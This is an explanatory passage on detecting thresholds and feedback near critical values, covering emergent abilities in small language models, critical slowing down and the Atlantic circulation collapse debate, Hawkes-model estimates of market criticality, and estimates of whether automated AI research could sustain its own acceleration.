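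Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training on two sets of exam questions. Performance rose sharply once the loss on general text fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy or by either of two continuous scores.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, models that had learned a general method and models that had not. The clusters remained when performance was measured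 with a continuous score. As size increased, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

A similar pattern appeared in 80 partly reset copies of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. After retraining on the same mixture of texts, some copies had learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, and others scored near zero. Every copy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

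Plots of emergent abilities usually contain one model per size, so a threshold can appear by chance. Suppose the probability that a model learns a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive sizes. With one model at each size, there is a 57 per cent chance that all the failures come at smaller sizes than all the successes. This would look like a clean threshold, and it could fall in any of the four gaps between sizes.

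Some thresholds in these experiments did appear to be real. No addition model with fewer than three layers reliably added the longer numbers, and a cluster of successes appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was smaller than the size at which most models succeeded, so a record with one model per size would tend to overestimate it.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten versions of each of five small language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, during training. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of a model and the next. The timing of this jump varied randomly between versions but was earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the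 task, while all twenty models of the two largest sizes did. The jump coincided with a change in attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on. When the researchers put the attention patterns from after the jump into the copy saved just before it, that copy gained most of the ability.

The average risk over many models can therefore rise smoothly while a company that trains one large model faces a jump in risk at a size it can't predict. The evidence comes from small models, because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much.

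### Slower recovery before a transition

A fitted threshold describes a change already in the data. Some systems also show signs that a transition is approaching. These systems, such as fish stocks and ocean currents, fluctuate around a balance and return to it after a disturbance. Near certain thresholds, they return more slowly.

A simple equation for such a system is

dx/dt = m − x²

where m is the remaining distance to the threshold. When m is positive, x has a stable balance at √m and an unstable one at −√m. If x falls below −√m, it keeps falling. As conditions worsen and m shrinks, the two points approach each other. At m = 0 they meet and vanish, and the system collapses.

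Let y be a small departure from the stable balance. Substituting x = √m + y gives dy/dt = −2√m y − y², and for small y the last term is negligible. Disturbances therefore shrink at the rate

r = 2√m

which falls to zero at the threshold. After a time τ, a fraction e^(−rτ) of a disturbance remains. That fraction is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between the system's state at one time and its state a time τ later.

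The variance follows from a balance between noise and recovery. If random shocks add variance at a constant rate s² and recovery removes it at the rate 2r times the current variance, the two are equal when

variance = s² / (2r)

Slower recovery thus raises both the autocorrelation and the variance.

| Distance to the threshold, m | Recovery rate, r | Autocorrelation after one unit of time | Variance, as a multiple of the first |
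|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 10 |

The variance only doubles over the first three-quarters of the distance to the threshold, so most of the increase comes late. Researchers call the whole effect critical slowing down. It also occurs in systems where events trigger further events, as the reproduction number approaches 1.

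A quantity that keeps growing, such as AI capability, has no equilibrium to return to. Analysts can subtract a trend and study the remaining fluctuations, but the result depends on which trend they choose. A very flexible trend absorbs slow fluctuations and hides the signal. If the trend is too stiff, part of the growth stays in the residuals and raises both measures.

### False alarms and missed transitions

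Researchers often look for evidence of these warning signs in the records of lakes, fisheries or climates that changed abruptly, checking whether variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand. In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings argued that selecting systems because they collapsed is misleading. They simulated systems whose conditions never changed but which occasionally collapsed by chance. The warning signs appeared more often in the runs that collapsed than in runs overall, even though no threshold was approaching.

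A system can collapse by chance only after a series of shocks has pushed it far from equilibrium. In the record, such a series looks like the large, slow fluctuations that are taken as warning signs, so selecting systems because they collapsed also selects records with apparent warnings. Boettiger and Hastings compared this error to the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence.

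Judging a warning sign also requires data on systems that showed it but did not collapse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a threshold, and variance is rising in 80 per cent of those 20 and in 10 per cent of the rest. Rising variance would then give 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14 per cent of alarms would be correct. A study limited to the 20 lakes would find the 80 per cent detection rate but miss the false alarms.

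Variance and autocorrelation can both rise for reasons other than an approaching transition. Stronger shocks increase the variance even if recovery hasn't slowed. Shocks that last longer increase the autocorrelation. Recovery may also slow for a while and then speed up again without any transition.

Other transitions give no such sign, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety. In the equation above, a single shock larger than 2√m can push the system past its unstable balance while m, and therefore the recovery rate, stays constant. A sudden change in conditions can also take m from a safe value to below zero before anyone can collect enough data to see a trend. And recovery may not slow down if the restoring forces end abruptly, as they do for a ball that reaches the low rim of a steep-sided bowl.

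### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The most prominent attempt to turn warning signs into a date concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimated that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continue on their current path. A press summary in beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025* gives a range from 2025 to 2095, with a central estimate of 2050.

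Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, according to the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP). The Ditlevsens therefore used sea-surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 as a substitute and found rising variance and autocorrelation.

*Timing the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023), a summary of the method, assumes that a control parameter moves toward its critical value at a constant speed, so m in the equation above falls linearly with time. Since r² = 4m, the square of the recovery rate r also falls linearly, and the date when it reaches zero is the date of collapse.

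That date is sensitive to small errors in the recovery rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 a year over 50 years. Its square falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and if it keeps falling at that pace, it reaches zero in another 89 years. If the present rate is actually 0.45, it takes 213 years, and if it is 0.35, it takes 48. With fifty yearly observations, the standard error of the recovery rate would be about 0.16, three times the 0.05 error in these examples. The Ditlevsens' method uses the data more efficiently than this two-point comparison, but it relies on the same extrapolation.

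In September 2024 they published updated code in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* after finding two coding errors. Both were in the estimation file, so the corrected code may give a different range from the 2025 to 2095 first published.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) reject calculating a tipping date from historical records. They question the assumptions behind the extrapolation, because the circulation may not behave like a system with one variable, and the record does not guarantee that it approaches its threshold at a constant speed. They also question whether surface temperatures in one region represent the strength of a circulation that spans an ocean.

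Their remaining concern is the quality of the temperature data, since coverage has changed over time and dataset producers had to fill gaps. Such changes can produce a false warning. Suppose the true autocorrelation is always 0.6. If early measurement errors have half the variance of the true fluctuations, the measured autocorrelation is 0.40. When better coverage reduces the error variance to a tenth of the true variance, the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.55, though the ocean has not changed. The measured variance would fall, so an analyst who checked both measures might notice the problem. But filling early gaps with long-run averages makes the early variance too low, so the measured variance rises as the gaps disappear.

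Ben-Yami and colleagues conclude that these uncertainties rule out predicting when the circulation will tip, even assuming that it has a tipping point and is approaching it. They do not claim that the circulation is safe, and Niklas Boers, one of the group, argues that the uncertainty calls for more caution because the probability of tipping increases with every tenth of a degree of warming.

The nature of the transition is also uncertain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse*, the oceanographer Andrew Watson suggests that the instability could lead to a less dramatic change than a shutdown, such as a shift in where surface water sinks. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessments that WCRP cites, a full collapse is unlikely within this century.

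Climate models, which calculate the circulation from physical laws, have not settled the matter either. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the circulation weakened but did not stop entirely in any of 34 models under extreme warming or extreme inflows of fresh water. Later that year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that the deep northern part of the circulation shut down in every high-emission simulation they examined that continued beyond 2100. The two results are compatible if a weak, shallow circulation survives, which Baker's group would not count as a collapse.

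## Detecting whether feedback is above its critical value

In some systems, events cause further events. A sale of shares prompts other sales, an earthquake sets off aftershocks, and a better AI system helps its developers build the next one. The reproduction number, n, is the average number of further events that one event directly causes. If n is below the critical value of 1, every chain of events eventually dies out, but if n is above 1, a chain can keep growing until something in the system changes.

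An outside trigger directly causes n events on average, those events cause n² more, and so on. For n below 1, the total, including the trigger itself, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

| n | Events per outside trigger | Events per trigger if n is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | no limit |

When n is near 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the estimated number of events per trigger. An estimate of 0.95 with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 0.99 is compatible with anything from 11 to 100 events per trigger. Small reductions in n also prevent many events when n is near 1. If n is 0.9, preventing a tenth of the outside triggers prevents a tenth of all events, while lowering n by a tenth, to 0.81, prevents almost half.

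### The Hawkes model

Records rarely show which event caused which. The Hawkes model, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971, infers this from timing. It assumes that every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

h(t) = b + n Σ w(t − tᵢ)

Here h(t) is the expected number of events per unit of time, b is the background rate of outside triggers, and the sum runs over all events before time t. The memory function w describes how long follow-on events take to arrive, and the total area under it is 1. In this model, n is called the branching ratio.

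A common choice for w is an exponential with an average delay τ. Suppose b is one event a minute, n is 0.5 and τ is 10 seconds. An isolated event then raises the rate from one a minute to four, and the increase fades over about half a minute. The long-run average rate must equal b plus n times itself, so it is b/(1 − n), or two events a minute in this example. Earlier events therefore trigger a share n of all events, and the rest come from outside.

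The likelihood has a simple form. The probability that nothing happens during a period is e to the power of minus the total expected count for that period, and the probability density of an event at time tᵢ is h(tᵢ). Multiplying these and taking logarithms gives

log L = Σ log h(tᵢ) − ∫ h(t) dt

where the integral covers the whole record. A computer searches for the values of b, n and τ that make log L largest.

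In 2014, Stephen Hardiman and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud proposed a much quicker estimate. Triggered events arrive in clusters, which makes counts more variable. In windows much longer than the memory, the variance of the count divided by its mean is 1/(1 − n)², so

n = 1 − √(mean / variance)

Independent events have a variance equal to their mean, which gives an n of 0. A variance of four times the mean gives 0.5, and a variance of 100 times the mean gives 0.9.

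Changes in the background rate also raise the variance, so this formula can give a high n even without feedback. Suppose events never trigger each other, but the background rate is 100 an hour on quiet days and 300 an hour on busy days, with equal numbers of each. Hourly counts have a mean of 200 and a variance of 10,200, so the formula gives an n of 0.86. With counts for whole eight-hour days, it gives 0.95. The true value is 0, and longer windows increase the error.

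### Are financial markets close to critical?

In 2012, Filimonov and Sornette fitted the Hawkes model to price changes in E-mini futures, heavily traded contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares, to estimate how many were responses to news and how many to earlier price changes. They used an exponential memory and windows of roughly 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onward. The timing suggested that automated trading had brought the market closer to the point where it could crash without any news.

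Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disputed this in 2013 with data on the same contract. They found that the memory function decays as a power law instead of an exponential, with an exponent of about 1.15 for delays up to roughly 1,000 seconds and about 1.45 for longer delays, up to a million seconds (about 12 days). With this memory function, n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They concluded that the market had always been nearly critical and that only the speed of its reactions had changed.

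Faster reactions can make n appear to rise because a fit to a short window treats reactions that take longer than the window as background. Suppose n is always exactly 1 and the share of follow-on events that take longer than s is (s₀/s)^0.15, where s₀ is the shortest delay. If s₀ is 10 seconds, 46 per cent of follow-on events arrive within ten minutes, and a fit to ten-minute windows would give an n of roughly 0.46. If faster trading cuts s₀ to a tenth of a second, the share rises to 73 per cent, and the fitted n would rise to roughly 0.73.

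But a Hawkes model whose memory function lasts for days can treat almost any slow change in activity as a delayed response to earlier events. In a reply published in 2015, Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events whose rate sometimes shifted and fitted the Hawkes model to them. Their estimate of n was near 1, although the true value was 0. They also showed that outliers and imprecise time stamps could bias the estimate, and rejected the claim that markets had always been critical.

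Later work by Sornette's group let the background rate vary over time and chose how flexible to make it using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. In 2019, Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette strongly rejected the hypothesis that n equals 1 in the markets they studied. A 2021 follow-up covered the E-mini contract and euro-dollar trading. With a flexible background rate, estimates of n depended little on window length and were usually far from 1.

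| Study | Memory function | Background rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filimonov and Sornette, 2012 | exponential | constant within short windows | n rises from 0.3 to above 0.7 |
| Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013 | power law | no separate long-term trend | n near 1 throughout |
| Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019 | flexible | changes over time | n = 1 rejected |

The later results are more convincing because they remove a known cause of false findings of criticality. They don't fully settle the dispute, since a flexible background can also absorb real feedback that takes hours or days. Slow feedback and a drifting background are hard to tell apart in the data, as are capability and oversight when they grow together. There is good evidence that a large share of short-term price changes are reactions to other price changes, but only weak evidence that the market is exactly at the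 critical value of 1. The reported rise since 1998 is also uncertain because it depends on treating slow reactions as background.

### Power laws without criticality

Another common argument for criticality relies on the sizes of chains of events. When n is exactly 1, the probability that a chain contains s events falls approximately as s^(−1.5), a power law. Neuroscientists have found similar distributions in the sizes of bursts of brain activity and have inferred that the brain operates near a critical point.

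Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2017 that power-law statistics are not reliable evidence that a system is at a critical point. They found power laws in networks of interacting units whose activity was irregular and away from any critical point. The same power laws appeared when they replaced the units with independent ones that fluctuated at random and could not trigger each other. Even a more demanding test, which checks whether bursts of different lengths have the same average shape after rescaling, failed to distinguish critical from noncritical systems.

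A system well below the critical value can also produce a power law over the observed range. If each event causes a Poisson-distributed number of others, the distribution of chain sizes s is approximately proportional to s^(−1.5) multiplied by an exponential cutoff. The cutoff is at about 190 events when n is 0.9 and about 20,000 when n is 0.99. A record with few chains longer than 100 events could therefore look critical when n is 0.9, even though the average chain has only ten events. Similarly, heavy-tailed losses, such as those from data breaches, are not evidence that one loss causes another.

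### When AI research would sustain its own acceleration

The same question arises for AI systems that do AI research. If better software enlarges the effective research workforce, and that workforce improves the software further, progress could accelerate without more human staff or computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, assess the evidence for this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

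Their model uses the idea production function that economists apply to research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is software quality, for instance how little computing power a system needs for a given task, and E is effective research labor. As in the race between capability and oversight, λ measures how strongly extra labor speeds up research, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

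Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if the numerator and the denominator grow equally fast, which requires λ times the growth rate of E to equal β times the growth rate of A. The ratio

r = λ / β

is therefore the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labor. Economists call it the returns to research effort.

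If AI systems do all the research, effective labor E is proportional to software quality A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that can run. One doubling of labor then leads to r doublings of software quality, which lead to r further doublings of labor, so r acts as a reproduction number. Growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1, exponential if r equals 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1.

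The feedback exponent is p = 1 + β(r − 1). Li and colleagues took estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from Chan and colleagues. With these values, r and p are both about 1.39, and they are nearly equal only because β is close to 1. If λ were 2.8 and β were 2, r would be 1.4 but p would be 1.8.

Growth can be rapid even when r is below 1 if some input grows for outside reasons. Suppose the number of chips running automated researchers grows at a steady rate. In the long run, effective labor grows at that rate multiplied by 1/(1 − r), the same factor as for events. If the number of chips triples every year, effective labor grows ninefold a year if r is 0.5 and 81-fold if r is 0.75. But the growth would slow once the number of chips stopped rising.

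### Estimates of the returns ratio

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate of 1.39 is the ratio of the average λ to the average β, and Chan and colleagues give no interval for it. The 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which other work also cites, is for one subfield, not the average.

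The table lists the three intervals. The last two columns show the probability that r is above 1 if each interval comes from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of r follows a bell curve, or from a normal distribution.

| 90% interval for r | Probability that r exceeds 1, log-normal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73–2.09 | 74% | 84% |
| 0.38–2.71 | 51% | 78% |
| 1.07–3.21 | 97% | 96% |

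Two of the three intervals include 1. For the widest, the probability that the value is above 1 goes from 50% to more than 75% depending on the assumed shape of the distribution. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but such arguments depend on a few uncertain measurements.

One weak point is the measure of research labor. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. If that count grew by 20 per cent a year while true research effort, including work in neighboring fields, grew by 30 per cent, an estimate of 1.39 should have been 0.96. If effort grew more slowly than the count, the estimate would be too low.

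Software quality is also hard to define. The existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the finished model runs. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether r is similar for both. The true r could be higher than these estimates, which mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run. Gains in the quality of automated researchers could also raise r, if one excellent researcher can do work that no number of mediocre ones could do.

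### Compute grew at the same time

The estimates also come from a period when computing power grew very fast. Developers usually infer software progress as the part of AI progress that extra compute doesn't explain, but some methods work well only at a large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with a little. Attributing all of this gain to software overestimates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, and therefore overestimates r.

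An r of 1.39 would fall below 1 if more than 28 per cent of the measured software progress depended on growing compute, which is plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the efficiency of training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. For the same growth in research effort, an r of 1.39 at the largest scale would correspond to 0.61 at small scale.

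Their appendix gives an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. While compute exceeds software quality, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. If compute stops growing, software quality soon overtakes it, and further improvements to algorithms add nothing. Data from the years when compute was growing would show a steady return to software research and no sign of the limit.

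### Can researchers replace experiments?

Fixed compute could also limit the feedback directly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace compute in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for runaway growth in three cases:

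- If the elasticity is above 1, labor can replace compute, and r has to exceed 1.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share of research has to exceed 1. If that share is a third, r has to exceed 3.
- If it is below 1, compute limits effective research however much labor there is, so growth runs away only if ideas become easier to find over time.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and employees are good substitutes. The elasticity is the slope from regressing the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage relative to the price of compute.

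In a second version of the model, the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages because models grew faster than compute prices fell. This version adds the logarithm of training compute to the regression. The table gives the results, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Data | Elasticity, input is compute | Elasticity, input is large experiments |
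|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The first version implies that labor can easily replace compute, and the second that it can't replace compute at all. An elasticity can't be negative, but all four negative estimates are within two standard errors of 0. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar. But in the last row, even the first version gives an elasticity below 1, which would rule out runaway growth unless ideas became easier to find.

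The data are too weak to distinguish between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. If headcount had been unrelated to prices and training compute, that regression would have given an elasticity of 0 on average, regardless of the true elasticity.

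An elasticity below 1 can still allow a large acceleration before compute becomes the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of 0.83, in which unlimited AI labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If compute and labor start with equal weight, the maximum speedup is 2 to the power of s/(1 − s), where s is the elasticity. This is 2-fold at 0.5, about 30-fold at 0.83 and about 1,000-fold at 0.91. A bottleneck can therefore prevent a critical time while still allowing a 30-fold speedup, at which a year of progress would take less than two weeks.

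Ho and Whitfill's article also considers compute as an input. An automated summary posted with it gives yearly logarithmic growth rates of 1.1 for software quality, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labor. With compute's share at about two-thirds, combined inputs grew at 1.15, which gives an r of 0.96. If compute is held fixed, only labor's one-third share remains and r falls to about 0.3. On these figures, software feedback with fixed compute would be well below its critical value.

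### The strength of the loop before full automation

So far, these conditions assume that AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough at the present level of automation. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, as in the studies of police and crime, and multiply the elasticities along the loop. Progress accelerates by itself if

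return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to software quality > 1

With full automation, effective labor grows in proportion to software quality. If labor were the only input to research, the last two factors would multiply to 1, and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because software quality and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points when software efficiency doubles, so the last factor is 6.5. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise effective research effort by about 15 per cent.

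Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit when 3.7 Sonnet was released, their productivity rose about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). Multiplying the three factors gives 0.56, well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and labor is only one input to research, so the true product for this period may be even lower.

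However, the result is sensitive to the return to research. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, that would make the return 2.1 and the product 1.18, above the threshold. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If three-quarters of the gain in log productivity came in the last eight points, the product for those eight would be about 0.84 even with a return of 1.

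A product above 1 may not last, because AI may help with only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half of the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. A self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms might therefore have little effect elsewhere.

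Companies could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute to estimate how easily one can substitute for the other, without relying on prices. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

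### Fast growth without self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking what happens to a small extra gain in capability. His reproduction number is

n = χa / σ

where a is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of this effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small gain grows over successive development cycles if n is above 1 and fades if n is below 1.

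The number n equals r when x is the logarithm of software quality and AI does all the research, because the idea production function then gives σ = β and χa = λ. Cunningham and colleagues' condition has the same form but applies to a partly automated process, where χa is smaller.

Burtsev's model adds a delay, τ, before a gain in capability improves research. If v is the current speed of progress and ξ is a small gain above the expected path, then

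dξ/dt = v [χa ξ(t − τ) − σ ξ(t)]

The speed v multiplies both terms, so it cannot change which of them is larger. More staff or more chips can therefore make progress much faster without changing n, unless they also change χ, a or σ. This means the steepness of a capability curve is not evidence for or against self-amplification.

Just above the critical value, gains grow so slowly that they are hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Raising the research speed speeds this growth only up to a limit, because a gain can multiply by at most n in each delay. If n is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however large the research effort. A fixed delay in each round also rules out a critical time, as Ord argued and as Li and colleagues prove for a delayed version of their model.

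In the paper's simulations, the speed of progress can be a misleading guide to whether feedback is above its critical value. Without feedback, the model takes 24 years to reach a first capability threshold and 96 years to reach a second. With weak feedback, n never exceeds 0.18, but the model reaches the second threshold 22 years sooner. With stronger feedback, n peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again before the model reaches the first threshold, which still takes only 13 years. Burtsev chose the parameter values for illustration, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

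Measurements at a single company could also miss feedback that runs between companies. Suppose that each improvement at one of three companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.2 at each of the other two. The feedback within each company is below the critical value of 1, but each improvement leads to 1.1 others in total, so the three companies together are above it.

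### Why the expected wait is infinite

The formula for the critical time shows why uncertainty about r makes the average wait infinite, even if r is certainly above 1. Without random shocks, the wait is

T = 1 / ((p − 1)g)

where g is the current growth rate. The wait exceeds t whenever p − 1 is below 1/(gt). If the probability density of p − 1 has some positive value d at zero, then for large t

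P(T > t) ≈ d / (gt)

Doubling t halves this probability, so it declines too slowly for the average wait to be finite. Li and colleagues prove that the result also holds when improvements arrive at random. Their example uses a log-normal distribution based on the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 and includes only the cases with r above 1. The probability that the wait exceeds t months is then about 8.7/t for large t. Waits between 10 and 100 years therefore add about 20 months to the average, waits between 100 and 1,000 years add another 20, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount.

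A forecast based only on the central estimate of r leaves out the possibility that r is 1 or less, in which case the critical time never comes. With an r of 1.39 and the growth rate that Li and colleagues use, the formula gives a wait of about 17 months, close to the median for cases with r above 1. But their distribution gives a 26 per cent probability that r is 1 or less, and including those cases raises the median to about 27 months.

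The infinite average comes from the model and is not a prediction, since physical limits would change r long before such waits ended. The average is therefore useless as a summary, and a forecast should instead give the median and the probability that r is at most 1. The number of events per outside trigger, 1/(1 − n), also has an infinite average, even if n is certainly below 1, as long as the probability density of n just below 1 is positive.
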